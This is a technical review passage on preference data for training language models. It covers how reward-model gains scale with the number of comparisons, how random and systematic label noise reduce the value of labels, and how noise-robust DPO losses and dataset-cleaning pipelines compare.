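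The choice between the two curves would matter more for much larger datasets. If both are fitted to the same gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a further thousandfold increase in data adds 111% of the earlier rise under $\log M$, but 85% under $\sqrt{\log M}$. Either way, a developer would pay a thousand times as much for roughly the same gain again. Bai and colleagues found that each doubling of the data added about the same amount of accuracy, which fits $\log M$. The power laws in *WorldPM* describe the loss on test pairs, so they don't directly conflict with either curve.

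In the theory, a model gains only by choosing responses that appeared in the comparisons, but this experiment used only new prompts for testing. None of the test responses had appeared in a comparison, so the whole gain came from the reward model's ability to generalize. Aouad and colleagues present the selection problem as an analogy, and the good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for their explanation of it.

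The dataset also grew in an unusual way, by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. HelpSteer2 has about a thirtieth as many pairs as the largest dataset but covers ten times as many prompts. Hou and colleagues' results on maths suggest that a reward model would learn more from a dataset of the same size with fewer comparisons per prompt. With such a dataset, the curve could be higher or flatten at a different rate, but this experiment can't show which.

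The gold scores didn't quite follow the bell curve that the theory assumes either. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The square-root curve still fitted well, so the fit doesn't seem to depend on that exact distribution.

### The same curve with noisy labels

The noisy runs used the same responses, order of comparisons and starting weights as the clean ones, and differed only in their labels. The simulated annotator chose between responses at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, instead of always preferring the one with the higher gold score. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, a typical noise rate for human data. The fit was slightly looser, but the gains still flattened in the same way.

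Aouad and colleagues also prove that the law holds for noisy labels, but the proof is useful only for enormous datasets. They rank responses by how often they win, then subtract an allowance for ranking mistakes from the gain. At 300,000 comparisons, that allowance is about 30 standard deviations of reward even at the most favourable noise level, while the largest possible gain is about 5. At realistic sizes, the evidence for the noisy version therefore comes from the experiment. They suggest that the law fits noisy labels less closely there because noise needs more comparisons to average out.

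Noise can reduce the gains even when R² is high. Each curve has its own intercept and slope, so the curves for clean and noisy labels could both fit well while showing very different gains from the same number of comparisons. The formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. If noise made 300,000 labels only as useful to the reward model as 30,000 clean ones, the leading term would drop by about 10%, from 3.55 to 3.21. To make up that small loss with more labels of the same kind, a developer would need ten times as many.

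The simulated mistakes were also milder than many human ones. The annotator mostly erred on pairs with similar gold scores, where picking the wrong response does little harm, and its mistakes were independent of each other, whereas human annotators share blind spots. Aouad and colleagues say that tests with human preferences are still needed.

### Comparisons chosen along the way

The formula assumes that the developer fixes all the pairs before seeing any labels. Choosing them one at a time has a limited benefit if the pool of responses stays the same. With perfect labels, a knockout tournament finds the best of 300,001 responses in 300,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair covers only about 775 responses with the same number of comparisons. The tournament therefore raises the leading term by almost 40%, but the term still grows as the square root of $\log M$.

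The pool changes if the developer keeps updating the language model and collecting labels on its new responses. For this case, the OpenAI team calculated from its reinforcement learning curve that splitting the training into $k$ rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Going from one round to ten would then add as much as going from ten to a hundred. The team expects the formula to break down when the rounds become very short. Asghari and colleagues updated their model almost continuously, and their gains may follow a different curve, since they fitted a power law to their win rates.

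## What wrong labels cost, and whether more data makes up for them

If 30% of a dataset's labels disagree with the reference standard, collecting more labels may solve the problem completely or not help at all. The noise rate doesn't show which, because it counts random mistakes, honest disagreement and systematic bias together.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random mistakes come from misclicks and hurried reading, and can affect any pair. They reduce the share of labels that favor the better response, but most labels still favor it as long as fewer than half are wrong, so a large enough dataset averages the mistakes out.

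People honestly disagree when two responses are about equally good. If 55% prefer one of them, the other 45% haven't made an error, and with enough labels a reward model can learn the correct margin of 0.2.

Systematic bias is different because the errors all favour the same kind of answer. Suppose a short answer is better by a margin of 0.3, so careful readers choose it 57% of the time, but annotators unconsciously add 0.5 to the longer answer's score. The margin becomes −0.2, and only 45% of their labels favour the short answer. With 101 labels, the majority picks the wrong answer about 84% of the time. With 1,001 labels, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

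### How many labels a mistake costs

For random mistakes, a short calculation gives the price. Score each label +1 if it favours response A and −1 if it favours B. If people choose A with probability $p$, the average score is $\delta = 2p - 1$, or 0.1 when 55% choose A. Now reverse each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The average becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\delta - \varepsilon\delta = (1-2\varepsilon)\delta$$

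When the two responses are close, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1, with or without mistakes. The average of $n$ labels therefore has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. To judge the lead as reliably as before, the smaller average must stand out from the random error by the same factor:

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\delta\sqrt{n_{\text{noisy}}} = \delta\sqrt{n_{\text{clean}}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{n_{\text{noisy}}}{n_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

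| Labels reversed | Noisy labels needed per clean label | Value of one noisy label, in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 25 | 0.04 |
| 45% | 100 | 0.01 |

The rule understates how many extra labels are needed when most people prefer the same response. If 95% of people agree, correct labels hardly vary, so reversing 20% of them raises the number of labels needed to estimate the size of the majority about tenfold. But it still takes few labels to show which response is better.

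Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reached the same factor for a whole language model. They prove that a model trained with their noise-corrected version of DPO falls short of the best possible reward by at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping this limit fixed while $\varepsilon$ rises requires $n$ to grow as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The proof assumes a simplified model, a known rate of mistakes and a starting model that already covers the relevant kinds of response. It also compares two guarantees, and actual needs could differ. But Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed a broader family of training methods in a different way, and found that the number of pairs needed grows at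 least this fast when the preferences are hard to tell apart.

By this measure, a label from an annotator who errs 20% of the time is worth 2.25 labels from one who errs 30% of the time, so it is the better buy if it costs less than 2.25 times as much. Reducing the error rate from 40% to 30% makes each label four times as valuable, while reducing it from 10% to zero adds only about 56% to its value. Extra care therefore helps most when the labels are bad, and a developer whose labels are already fairly good may do better to buy more of them.

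### Three votes on one pair, or one vote on each of three pairs

A majority vote makes a label more accurate, but not always by enough to justify the extra votes. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Under the rule, the resulting label is worth $(1 - 2 \times 0.216)^2 = 0.32$ clean labels. Using the same three votes to label three separate pairs is worth $3 \times 0.16 = 0.48$ clean labels, about 50% more.

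Taking a majority also discards whether the vote was unanimous. All three annotators agree 37% of the time, and when they do, they are right 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, which is no better than a single vote. Giving the unanimous labels more weight raises the value of the three votes to 0.37, which is still less than the value of three votes on separate pairs.

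The calculation includes only the cost of votes. If producing a new pair costs about as much as one judgment or more, three votes on one pair become better value for money, even when they are combined by simple majority. A new pair can easily cost that much when annotators write the prompts themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

Repeated votes also help when annotators differ in skill. Suppose half are right 90% of the time and the other half guess. Their average accuracy is 70%, and treating all labels alike makes each worth 0.16. A developer who knew who was guessing could discard those labels. The remaining labels are worth 0.64 each, so the total value of the set would double. Developers can identify the guessers cheaply by comparing annotators' labels on some shared pairs.

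When annotators share an error, a second vote is worth paying for only if it comes from someone who doesn't share it, such as a specialist checking facts that the others tend to get wrong.

### A controlled test

The best-known measurement of how label noise affects a trained model comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) at Google. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, they trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies. An 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the correct labels and later judged the results. For each prompt, the small model wrote eight responses, which the researchers randomly split into four pairs.

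They then added noise using three simulated annotators. The first reversed labels at random. The second chose between responses with the Bradley–Terry probability, after dividing the margin between their scores by a "temperature" that controlled how predictable its choices were. The third added a separate random error to each response's score and chose the response with the higher total. The researchers tuned each annotator to noise rates between 5% and 50% and repeated every experiment five to ten times.

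Below a noise rate of 30%, each 10-point rise in noise lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same rise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's abstract mentions a 30-point drop without saying that it applies only in this range, where the labels are already close to random. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat the SFT model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels carried no information, training made the model slightly worse.

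The $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule is a plausible explanation for this shape. If Gao and colleagues used every training entry in the summary dataset, they had about 370,000 pairs. By the rule, 30% random noise makes these equivalent to about 60,000 clean pairs, which is still plenty for a small model. The equivalent falls to about 15,000 at 40% noise, fewer than 4,000 at 45%, and zero at 50%. With a small dataset, the steep part of the curve would probably start at a lower noise rate.

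The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same error rate. This is a little surprising, since the annotator that follows Bradley–Terry errs mainly on close pairs. But making it err 40% of the time required a temperature so high that its choices on fairly clear pairs also became erratic.

At a temperature of 1, the simulated annotator follows the gold model's own Bradley–Terry probabilities. Interpolating between the temperature settings they list suggests that this alone would produce a noise rate of about 21% on the summaries and 29% on the helpfulness data. If the gold model's margins are about the right size, honest disagreement could account for much of the 20 to 40% noise that researchers commonly report in ordinary preference data.

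Stronger regularization didn't reduce the damage and sometimes made it worse. This was true of both a larger KL penalty and higher dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. None of the three annotators had a systematic bias, so the experiment can't show how much damage such a bias would do.

### Why reward models seem so tolerant

Shen and colleagues got more encouraging results with reward models. They reversed labels at random in four datasets (Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena) and trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. With 30% of the labels reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and the researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

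That measure makes the models look more tolerant of wrong labels than they are, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing gets 71% of that. A model that keeps 78.9% of its best accuracy is right about 55% of the time, so it has lost roughly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The lowest figure came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic-HH. On UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena votes, every model kept over 92%.

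Noise also made the models less confident. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, but for most pairs they stayed on the correct side of it, so accuracy changed little. The probabilities fell fastest for Anthropic-HH and the Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers suspect that Anthropic-HH's labels were noisier to begin with.

This loss of confidence is a form of the parameter shrinkage that Deng and colleagues described. It does no harm in best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, but it matters in RLHF, where the size of the margins determines how far the language model moves for a given KL penalty. Larger margins also shrink by a greater proportion. With 20% of labels reversed, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.57, while one of 4 becomes only 1.32. No learned margin can exceed 1.39, because even a perfect response loses 20% of its comparisons. More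 labels won't correct this, because these are exactly the values that minimize the standard loss.

Adding data didn't reliably help. On RewardBench, larger versions of the same dataset often did no better than smaller ones, and 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic-HH. Doubling a dataset did raise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, though larger models gained less. The held-out labels come from the same process as the training labels, so a model that learned a bias common to both would be scored as correct for reproducing it.

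### Clear preferences survive more noise

Im and Li explain why some preferences are easier to learn from noisy labels than others. A language model represents each text as a long list of numbers. If the examples that call for one answer form a tight cluster, far from those that call for the other, their labels support the same simple rule and random mistakes cancel out quickly. In their analysis, the error rate on new examples can then stay near zero until close to 50% of the labels are wrong. If the clusters overlap, accuracy falls almost linearly as the share of wrong labels grows.

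They checked this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two sets of statements written to test a model's personality. The model represented the two kinds of statement in the first set, about willingness to make "acausal trades", very differently. The difference was less than a third as large in the second set, about a desire to remove safety precautions. As the noise rate rose, accuracy soon declined on the second set but held up longer on the first, whether they trained with DPO or the related methods IPO and SLiC.

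A stronger starting model may partly make up for bad labels. An instruction-tuned version of the same Llama separated the statements more clearly and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both.

These tests were simpler than learning from most preference data, because the model only had to learn which of two fixed answers to give. Preferences between long open-ended responses probably overlap much more. The theory also covers only the early part of training, before the model has time to memorize individual wrong labels.

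### Changing the loss

If more labels can't undo the shrinking of margins, a different loss might. Write $m$ for the margin and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss. Three alternatives use an assumed rate of mistakes, $\varepsilon$:

$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

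$$L_{\mathrm{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^m + a}{e^m + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as only probably right. Robust DPO (rDPO) is the corrected loss from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces unbiased DPO (UDPO) and a version for reward models. The table shows how hard one pair pushes the margin in the direction of its label when $\varepsilon$ is 20%.

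| Loss | Model agrees with the label (margin 3) | Model undecided (margin 0) | Model disagrees (margin −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| UDPO | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

cDPO stops the model from becoming overconfident, but it makes the shrinking worse. When people all agree and mistakes reverse 20% of the labels, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 1.39 and cDPO at only 0.75.

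rDPO pushes harder on every pair, including those with wrong labels, but the pushes add up correctly. On an undecided pair, 80% of labels push the right way and 20% the wrong way, for an average of $0.6 \times 0.83 = 0.50$, exactly what clean labels would give under DPO. This removes the bias but not the random error, so rDPO still needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. It also has no natural stopping point, because the loss on any single pair keeps falling as the margin grows.

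UDPO largely ignores labels that the model rates as very unlikely, on the assumption that they are probably mistakes. Apart from a constant, it equals the ordinary likelihood of the noisy labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered that likelihood and rejected it because its average value differs from that of the clean loss. UDPO's minimum is still in the right place, provided the assumed noise rate is correct.

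Wang and colleagues argue that UDPO is also safe if the assumed error rate is too high, so developers needn't know the true rate. However, their proof assumes that everyone would agree on every pair if nobody made mistakes. If nobody made mistakes but only 70% of people preferred one response, UDPO with an assumed rate $\varepsilon$ of 30% would treat that preference as certain. It would also turn a 60% preference into 75%. If much of the noise in real data is honest disagreement, a high setting would exaggerate many weak preferences.

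### How much the new losses recover

In the most favourable test, rDPO recovered all the performance lost to wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels reversed. A sentiment classifier gave the rDPO model an average score of 0.99, the same as a model trained on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. By the rule, these pairs were worth only about 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough for such a simple task. When they used a reward model and reinforcement learning instead, the reversed labels lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.78, and the corrected loss raised it to 0.94.

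Wang and colleagues used harder tasks and had GPT-5 compare each trained model with its SFT version. They reversed labels in data that may already have contained mistakes. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, reversing 40% of all labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 45%. The table gives win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels reversed.

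| Loss | Helpful replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

On helpful replies, reversing 40% of the labels lowered DPO's score by 15.6 points, but rDPO's by only 3.6 and UDPO's by 5.2. But on summaries, most of the advantage over DPO existed before any labels were reversed. IPO already led DPO by 14 points, although it only aims for a fixed margin on every pair and doesn't correct for wrong labels. Much of the gain may therefore come from preventing DPO's margins from growing too large, which would help even with clean labels.

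Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), uses distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well on a range of datasets similar to the one at hand. The same paper also tests problems in the SFT data, which relabelling can't fix. When that data included text from an untuned GPT-2-large model, DPO on unchanged preference pairs got less reward at the same KL divergence, and caught up only at about 10 nats from its starting point.

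Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) confirm some of these rankings and contradict others in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. They trained Llama-2-7B on similar tasks with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels reversed, and had GPT-5.1 compare each model with one trained by ordinary DPO on equally noisy data. Wins exceeded losses by 22 to 41 percentage points for rDPO and by 24 to 52 for Dr. DPO. cDPO lost to ordinary DPO in every case, by 9 to 24 points. IPO also lost in every case, by 11 to 42 points, although it had done well in the other study. The two studies used different models and training settings, and for IPO these differences seem to matter more than the noise.

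Other methods try to identify which labels are wrong. According to Qu and colleagues, ROPO reduces the influence of highly uncertain pairs and alternates this training with filtering. Their own method trains a small network to weight each pair, rewarding it when the language model's preferences stay the same after a program translates the prompt into Chinese and back. With 20% of the summary labels reversed, the network gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and reversed ones 0.33. With 40% of the dialogue labels reversed, the weights were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished them. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, instead penalize individual risky words in rejected responses, and report a drop of only 2.9% when 20% of labels are reversed.

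All these experiments reversed labels at random, which is the kind of noise the corrected losses assume. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to mistakes that are more common on some pairs than others, but the error rate must stay below half on every pair. A bias shared by annotators can push it above half. In the example of annotators who favour long answers, 55% of the labels on the pair are wrong, so UDPO would train the model to prefer the longer answer at any permitted setting. Only information from outside that group of annotators could reveal the error.

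## Whether cleaning a dataset does more than enlarging it

Cleaning can catch mistakes that a corrected loss can't, because another person, or more often another model, reviews each pair. The developer then keeps the pair, removes it or flips its label. Whether this helps more than buying extra pairs depends mostly on how often the second review is right.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li built a benchmark, PrefCleanBench, to compare 13 automatic cleaning methods on Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They cleaned each dataset with each method, trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, and then trained it with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they repeated the training on the uncleaned data.

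Five tests flag suspect pairs. In single-judge filtering, GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, and a pair is flagged if the rejected response scores higher. Reward-gap filtering trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs with the smallest average margins. Majority voting uses six reward models published by other groups and flags a pair if at least four prefer the rejected response. A stricter version requires all six. The fifth test, the difficulty gap, compares how much seeing the prompt helps a model predict each response.

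Yeh and Li ran each test twice, once removing the suspect pairs and once flipping their labels. The other three methods only remove data. Two of these keep 6,000 prompts with many or varied topic tags and do not use the labels.

The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained models' responses. The first figure in each cell is for removing suspect pairs and the second for flipping them.

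| Test | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Single judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority vote | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
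| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removing suspect pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping beat no cleaning in only three, one of them by 0.005 points. Of the 13 methods, only majority voting with removal improved the score on all four datasets.

To see why flipping labels did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as suspect. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so flipping the label can't help. Some of the marked pairs had been labeled correctly, and flipping made their labels wrong.

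Yeh and Li also looked at why several judges did better than one. GPT-4o and the committee disagreed mostly about pairs of similar quality, including pairs in which both responses suggested something harmful. Yeh and Li argue that a single judge has to guess on such pairs and so keeps half of them, while a committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But if each of six models were equally likely to favour either response, at least four would favour the rejected one only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a guessing judge. A likelier reason is that GPT-4o gives whole-number scores, so two similar responses may often tie, and tied pairs stay in the dataset.

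### How solid the gains are

Of the 52 cleaned models (13 methods on four datasets), only 22 had a higher average reward than the model trained on uncleaned data, but 45 had a win-tie rate above 50%. Much of this difference comes from counting ties as successes. If GPT-4o calls 40% of comparisons a tie and splits the rest evenly, the win-tie rate is 70% even though neither model is better. In one run with a different training method, cleaning HelpSteer2 by majority vote gave a win-tie rate of 70.5% while the average reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31. The win-tie rates also come from only 200 prompts, so chance alone can move them by about six points either way.

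Yeh and Li conclude that the best share of data to remove is between 20 and 30%, close to the usual estimates of noise in Anthropic-HH. They varied the share from 10 to 40% for two of the methods. The best share fell between 20 and 30% in three of the eight combinations of method and dataset when judged by average reward, and in five when judged by win-tie rate. On UltraFeedback, reward-gap filtering lowered the average reward at all four shares tested, from 4.11 with no cleaning to 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the scores for the same four shares were 6.00, 6.48, 5.88 and 5.87. Jumps of half a point between neighbouring settings suggest that many of the smaller differences in the benchmark are due to chance.

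Some results are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that voters unanimously judged mislabelled halved the average reward, while removing all the pairs that a majority judged mislabelled raised it by a third. The ones removed by unanimous vote are the most clearly mislabelled part of those removed by majority vote.

A larger gap in the design is that the results compare each cleaned dataset only with the full one, not with a random subset of the same size. The two methods that kept 6,000 prompts used under 4% of Anthropic-HH and ignored the labels, yet they raised the average reward from 6.00 to 6.72 and 6.77, more than half the gain from majority voting. Some of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from training on less data. Deng and colleagues, for example, found that a random sample of Reddit summaries beat the full set.

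The choice of scorer might also favour majority voting. Liu and colleagues at the company Skywork AI point out that most leading open reward models derive from Skywork's earlier models or training data. At least four of the six committee members do, and so does the reward model that produced the average scores. But when Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with OffsetBias, a reward model from another group, removal by majority vote still ranked first on all four datasets.

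Removing pairs by majority vote also raised the average reward in 30 of 32 further tests, which covered DPO and seven other training methods. Even rDPO, which already corrects for wrong labels, improved on every dataset. With four other base models, of one to seven billion parameters, the reward rose in all eight cases on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The first two datasets contain many replies to harmful requests, while the other two were rated under more closely specified schemes. Cleaning seems to help most on the datasets with the worst pairs, as expected if wrong labels harm training.

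Cleaning is also cheap. The six reward models took less than six hours on four GPUs to check all 160,000 Anthropic-HH pairs, and GPT-4o would have cost about $350. At the 10 to 70 cents that Liu and colleagues paid for each human label, $350 would buy 500 to 3,500 labels, enlarging the dataset by at most about 2%. Going by the scaling curves, an increase that small would make almost no difference. A developer who can download good reward models should therefore clean a dataset like Anthropic-HH before enlarging it.

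Like Qu and colleagues' method, two others deal with doubtful labels during training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects labels as training goes on, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives unreliable pairs less weight. The second paper compares both with ordinary DPO after reversing some of the labels. After two passes over the data, ordinary DPO won 41% of comparisons against a model trained on clean labels, while the two new methods each won 54%. But they also led ordinary DPO by about 11 points after one pass over clean labels, so part of their advantage does not come from handling wrong labels.

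### Cleaning 40 million public pairs

Liu and colleagues tested cleaning on a far larger scale. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of the pairs contained text written by language models. They first tried generating new responses to the prompts but lacked the resources to do this at scale, so they focused on getting more out of the existing pairs.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models first described each pair: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good response should contain and how to judge it. Human annotators then checked a small, varied set, called "gold". They could use search engines and other AI models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, and a reward model learned from it.

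The gold pairs showed where the reward model was weak. For each one, the pipeline retrieved $k$ similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct response, and the brackets round up. The pipeline brought in eight new pairs for each gold pair the model got wrong, four for each it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each it got right with 95% confidence. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the pipeline combined their answers.

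In the second stage, which needed no human annotators, Liu and colleagues trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair from the remaining tens of millions if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. In the end, they kept 26 million pairs and left out 14 million.

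An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the surviving pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. When Liu and colleagues used the new reward model for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B, the average on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9. With their previous 8-billion-parameter reward model, the average fell to 31.6.

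### What the cleaning contributed

The new reward models were trained on cleaner data than the old ones, and on far more of it, so those results can't separate the effect of cleaning from the effect of size. To separate them, Liu and colleagues used an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, and trained reward models on all the data gathered up to each round, with different amounts of cleaning. The table gives the models' average benchmark scores.

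| Round | No cleaning | Filtered with human guidance | The same, plus flipped pairs | Filtered by models alone | The same, plus flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Over eight rounds, adding preference pairs without cleaning them raised the reward model's score by 2.2 points, while filtering the same pairs with human guidance raised it by 8. In the second stage, another 12 million uncleaned pairs left the reward model no better than the seed model, but cleaned pairs continued to improve it. Pooling almost all the popular public datasets didn't help either; the resulting reward model averaged 68.9, compared with 69.4 for the best single dataset.

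This seems to conflict with *WorldPM*, in which millions of unchecked StackExchange votes improved reward models on objective tasks. But those votes came from people, whereas language models produced most of the labels in the Skywork collection. The model-produced labels probably share biases that adding more of them only reinforces.

Liu and colleagues also report that a model trained on 1.8% of the cleaned 16-million-pair mixture, or about 290,000 pairs, beat the 70-billion-parameter model. This shows that a team doesn't need tens of millions of pairs to train a very good reward model. As with the other small selected sets, though, the selection relied on much more data, in this case about a million pairs to train the filters. Adding more cleaned pairs also raised scores further.

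Further experiments used only the first round to test which part of the cleaning mattered. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the seed model's score, which could easily be chance. Filtering by people added 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar gold pairs as examples added 0.9 points compared with having them label without examples, at almost no extra cost.

People needed help too. Three versions of human checking started from the same seed model, which scored 71.0:

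| What the annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 (+0.4) |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for judging it | 72.1 (+1.1) |
| Also search engines, AI models and the full protocol | 74.2 (+3.2) |

The same annotators worked on a different set of pairs each time, so they couldn't remember their earlier answers. Before any checking, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from the bare view is therefore within the range of chance, but the gain from the full protocol is well outside that range. The annotators of most ordinary preference datasets had something close to the bare view. If this result holds more widely, a developer may get more from giving annotators better tools than from hiring more of them.

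"Human curation" in these experiments means people working with AI. When Liu and colleagues relabelled the gold pairs in several ways, people without AI tools matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched 75% and 63%, while language models with human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%. The comparison favours the last method, because people with AI tools had produced the original labels.

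The protocol also favours pairs with a clear answer, because annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences, and that the benchmarks mostly contain clear-cut pairs. Some of the 8-point gain may therefore reflect a closer match between training and test data. However, Liu and colleagues also found that the reward model agreed with people on 81% of an internal test set, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

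### What the human part cost

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week between them for about nine months. That makes roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at a cost of somewhere between $8,000 and $82,000. Liu and colleagues suggest planning a project by adding up three kinds of work:

$$B \approx c_H\,|D_{\text{gold}}| + c_{L1}\,|D_{\text{silver}}| + c_{L2}\,|D_{\text{auto}}|$$

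Here $B$ is the budget, each $|D|$ is a number of pairs, and each $c$ is the price per pair. They assume 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a label from a language model with human examples, and 1 cent for an automatic check. Their example divides $50,000 into 50,000 human labels, 500,000 model labels and several million automatic checks, but the human and model labels alone would use the whole budget. It could instead cover 50,000 human labels ($25,000), 200,000 model labels ($10,000) and 1.5 million automatic checks ($15,000).

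At these prices, half the money goes to about 3% of the pairs. The ablations suggest this spending is sensible, since filtering without human guidance gained much less. However, Liu and colleagues didn't test other ways of dividing the same budget, or compare cleaning with spending the money on new responses.

### Why flipping helped here

Flipping the labels of discarded pairs usually made results worse in PrefCleanBench, but it raised scores by as much as 5 points in the Skywork experiments. The final reward model's score rose from 85.8 to 88.6 when Liu and colleagues added flipped pairs from the 14 million they had discarded.

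The main reason is probably how accurately each pipeline identified wrong labels. In the table of rounds, flipping helped only when people had guided the filter. Without that guidance, flipping lowered the score in seven of nine measurements and raised it by at most 0.3 points in the other two. Liu and colleagues also had people check a sample of the flips. People agreed with 57% and 61% of the flips selected using two of the older reward models separately, and with 60% when both were used together. They agreed with 92% of the flips selected using the two reward models from the new pipeline.

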